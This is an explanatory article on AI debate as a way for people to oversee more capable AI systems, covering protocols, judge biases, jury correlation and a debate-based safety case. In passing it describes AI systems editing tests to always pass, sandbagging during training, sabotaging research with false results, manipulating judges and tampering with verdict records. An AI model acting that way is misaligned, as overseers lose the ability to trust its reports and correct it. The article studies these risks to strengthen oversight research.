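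A weak judge may need to see the proposer reply to the critic. When Kenton and colleagues prevented their judge from reasoning step by step, the critic began to bluff and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics, and accuracy recovered almost to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

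## What would debate need before people could rely on it to oversee AI?

Debate would have to work when arguments are too long for anyone to check, when judges have predictable blind spots, and when the debaters are more persuasive than any person. Researchers would also have to show that a system trained to win debates is honest in ordinary use. Theorists have made progress on long arguments, but the other problems are mostly open. Experiments with hidden documents can help with only some of these problems, because they leave out most of the original proposal.

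### The full proposal

Irving and colleagues wanted to train AI systems by having them play many debate games. Two copies of a system would each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a person picked the winner. The person may be unable to answer the question alone, but each reply should narrow the dispute. Suppose one system says that a 10,000-line program is safe to install, and the other says that it sends passwords to a stranger. They go on to disagree about one part of the program, then about one function, and finally about whether a particular line sends data outside the company, which a programmer can check. If debates usually expose lies in this way, a system trained on enough of them should learn to answer honestly from the start.

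| In the 2018 proposal | In a single-turn test over a hidden document |
|---|---|
| The systems choose their answers and may agree | Experimenters assign opposite answers |
| The systems take many turns | Each debater makes one argument |
| The dispute narrows to a point the judge can check | Debaters choose their quotations before they know what the other side will say |
| Training rewards the system that wins | Most debaters are people, or models without debate training |
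| Nobody may know the right answer | The experimenters know it |

Single-turn debate over a hidden document tests whether a judge can tell an honest advocate from a dishonest one when both know more than the judge and choose which evidence to show. A long debate also ends with a judge looking at a small piece of evidence and two accounts of what it means. If judges can't tell which advocate is honest about a short story, narrowing a larger dispute to a small piece of evidence won't help them much.

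### Arguments too large to check

Narrowing a dispute works only if the honest debater knows where the lie is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people in which they repeatedly changed the rules to stop dishonest tricks. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and settle on its meaning only after the opponent had replied. Cross-examination can stop this by making the debater commit to a meaning before knowing which one will be convenient. But Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

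For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because a standard test quickly shows that a number isn't prime without revealing its divisors. Alice splits her claim into two, that no divisor lies in the lower half of the possible range and that none lies in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, and Alice doesn't need to know either. Bob guesses, and Alice splits that half again. Reaching a single number takes about 1,000 splits, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

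In this case, Bob could win by showing the judge the test. But if he disbelieves Alice because of long experience that he can't turn into a test, he can only say that her argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob would say the same about a correct argument. The judge must then either side with Alice and accept obfuscated arguments, or side with Bob and reject sound arguments whenever they are long.

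Obfuscated arguments aren't a problem when Alice and Bob count how often "ship" occurs in a story, because Bob can count the occurrences in each half himself. A debater can read a 5,000-word story in full, so good results with hidden stories are only weak evidence that debate can cope with obfuscated arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to choose a part whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues about that part. If Bob is sure that the conclusion is false but can't locate the mistake, he can spread his doubt over all the parts. If Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, she will struggle to show that any one of his estimates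 is far off.

This works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be right. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, he implies that the whole argument has only a 37% chance. Even if Alice is right, she would have to convince a person that the probability for one step should be 100%, not 99.9%, and human judgment is rarely that precise.

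### Fifty papers out of 99

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice again breaks her claim into parts. Bob then either picks a part to debate further or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 can, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, she will be wrong about it about a quarter of the time. If he picks ten, she will be wrong about at least one of them about 96% of the time.

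If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false one could change the conclusion. Bob would then have to check nearly all of them, so the rules let him object that her claim is too sensitive.

Checking a paper may itself require breaking it into parts. With three layers like the first, a full check would involve almost a million items at the bottom. In each debate, Bob would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of following a lie all the way down, so about 200 repeated debates would expose Alice with 95% probability. But each extra layer multiplies the number of debates needed by four. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

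The newer protocol also gives stronger guarantees than the 2025 one. It makes honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed only that for any dishonest strategy, some reply would defeat it, and only on average over many questions.

Some sensitive claims are true. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound and support the assumption, Alice is right but still loses. Li and colleagues defend this outcome, arguing that people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a review of published research but less reassuring for the program of 10,000 lines, because "no line of this program steals passwords" is false if even one line does. Many of the claims that matter most for safety have this form, and debate can handle them only if someone finds a more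 stable way to argue for them.

### Judges with blind spots

When a judge answers the question that ends a debate, random errors are fairly harmless, because asking again or asking more people will average them out. But people also make systematic errors, and a debater who learns to win may learn where those errors occur. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. A judge who is right about 99% of questions offers little protection if the dishonest debater can make the debate depend on the other 1%.

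One such error is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes it as a challenge for scalable oversight in general. It may partly explain why, in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who started with a false belief were still wrong more than half the time after a debate. Irving gives the example of AI systems that do safety research. Many organisations plan to supervise these systems with debate or similar methods, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

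In a long debate, a judge may find each new argument so persuasive that they side with whoever spoke last. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that a dishonest debater can also stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. Single-turn debate avoids both problems, but only because it doesn't let debaters reply to each other.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a debate rule that assumes people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but doesn't require anyone to know which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the judge's answers to up to 1% of all possible questions with his own. Alice can win only if her argument survives any replacements he makes, so she needs several lines of support that don't all depend on the same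 few judgments.

People may be right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions that nobody would ordinarily ask. Those questions could all fall within the 1% that people get wrong. Irving acknowledges that the assumption would not make debate safe in this case.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. He also worried that the rule gives Bob too much power. If the dispute is about one computer program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, and Bob could overrule every one of them. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers to compare against. Otherwise, he would raise the permitted share until debate stopped making progress on useful work, then lower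 it a little. He admitted that this isn't an amazing option, since it sets the margin by what keeps debate useful rather than by what is safe.

### Would a jury help?

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If nine jurors each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. But on a question where a shared bias reduces each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time. A jury therefore makes the effect of a shared bias worse, which gives a dishonest debater even more reason to look for one.

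Hidden stories are a favourable test for combining several people's verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that combined verdicts on the same question were well above a single judge's in accuracy, which means that many of the mistakes were not shared. But people have little reason to share a prejudice about stories of space pilots. The result might not hold for a question on which most people lean the same way.

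AI models on a jury are less independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors made a panel of nine AI judges equivalent to about two independent ones. Under a standard formula, if any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. If *r* were 0.44, nine judges would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and a hundred to only 2.2. AI judges can also err in the same direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best judges made about 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer.

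### How much does the judge have to read?

People have limited time, so a method that required them to read everything would be of little use. *Debate is efficient with your time* works out the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. In its main method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. If there are *s* steps, each a simple logical operation, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify the step Bob means and three more for the step's result and its two inputs.

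Twenty-three bits is less than three typed characters, and the judge needs to inspect nearly that many. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must inspect at least log₂(*n*) of them, and letting the judge choose bits at random hardly lowers this limit.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. With limited power, Bob may be unable to find it in an obfuscated argument. The paper leaves open whether judges could still inspect so little in that case, or when some steps require human value judgments. Actual judges in Michael and colleagues' debates read far more than 23 bits and still made mistakes.

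People also make mistakes while checking, which is a reason to keep checks few as well as easy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows that each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. In the conference schedule example, an organiser working alone has to check 95 of the 100 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding the one violation. If the organiser wrongly reports a violation in 1% of checks, a flawless schedule will pass all 95 only 38% of the time. If an opponent can find the violation, the organiser has to make only one check.

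### From good verdicts to an honest system

Accurate verdicts don't by themselves make a system safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

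1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The use can tolerate some errors.

To support the claim that the system is good at debate, Buhl and colleagues ask for "exploration guarantees", meaning assurance that the system has tried the important strategies during training. Training can reward only what a system does, so a system that never tries its best arguments, perhaps deliberately, won't learn to use them. To keep the system honest once it is in use, they propose continuing to train it. This corrects faults only after they appear, which is acceptable if a fault is one misleading result among thousands, but not if a single dishonest act can do irreversible damage. They therefore restrict their argument to low-stakes settings.

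Hidden-document experiments bear mainly on the claim that skill at debate implies honesty. That claim holds only if the honest side keeps its advantage as both sides improve. Khan and colleagues' results with stronger debaters and Arnesen and colleagues' results with trained debaters support this.

When human judges reached the wrong verdict in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the most common problem was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. More capable systems should make this mistake less often. But in 25% of these debates, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence, and in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, 17% of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who misunderstood the question. Better debaters won't necessarily prevent such errors, and a dishonest one might learn to cause them. People building a safety case would therefore benefit from knowing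 whether judge errors become rarer or more common as debaters improve, even if overall accuracy is rising.

Winning with an honest answer also doesn't show that a system is honest in general. Experiments that assign the answers can't show that a system would choose the true one, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained attacked even correct solutions. Debate may still make the system that proposes solutions more honest, but that would need separate evidence.

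### Honest debaters who reveal too much

An honest debater on the correct side can still choose which true things to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a system could use this freedom for its own purposes. For example, a debater correctly arguing that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, although nobody asked who was to blame. The judge would reach the correct verdict from true statements, but would also form a belief about blame that the debater intended.

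Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model that biases that are each too small to make the debater lose can add up to a substantial disclosure over many rounds. Their partial remedy, which gives the judge more to check, is to let the opponent object to a bias that persists over several rounds, even if no single statement is far enough off to challenge.

Their model has many rounds, but a similar freedom exists in a single-turn debate. A debater who chooses three snippets can pick ones that settle the question and also reveal something confidential. Experiments that measure only judge accuracy would not detect this.

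### Could people judge systems that out-argue them?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change others' minds about British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

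The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This supports the word limits that most debate experiments impose. But the limited AI still matched some of the best debaters available, so a limit doesn't make it harmless.

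Nobody argued for the other side in these conversations, so they resembled consultancy more than debate. The outcome measured was also change of opinion on policy, not whether people reached the truth. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can expose a misleading argument. Hidden-document experiments suggest that having an opponent can protect the judge when there are good quotations to find, but nobody has tested this with debaters as persuasive as the AIs in these conversations.

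Pessimists make the more basic objection that a system capable enough to be worth supervising, and that plans ahead to win, will consider every way of winning, including manipulating the judge or tampering with the computer that records the verdict. A system that can't plan like this may be safe to listen to but too weak to help with the hard problems. Simpler cheating already happens. Li and colleagues note that AI systems being trained to program have edited tests to always pass instead of fixing the program.

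An opponent can point out manipulation that appears in the debate, but not an attack on the computer, so debate would have to be one safeguard among several. Its supporters accept that it isn't ready. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Irving works, says all current debate protocols are insufficient in at least some way and is asking researchers to improve them.

Irving and colleagues suspected early on that debate needs a judge above some threshold of reasoning ability and good values. They thought such a judge could use debate to keep much more capable systems honest, but that with a judge below the threshold, debate would achieve nothing or end in disaster. They had no proof that the threshold exists, and nobody has yet established whether people are above it.
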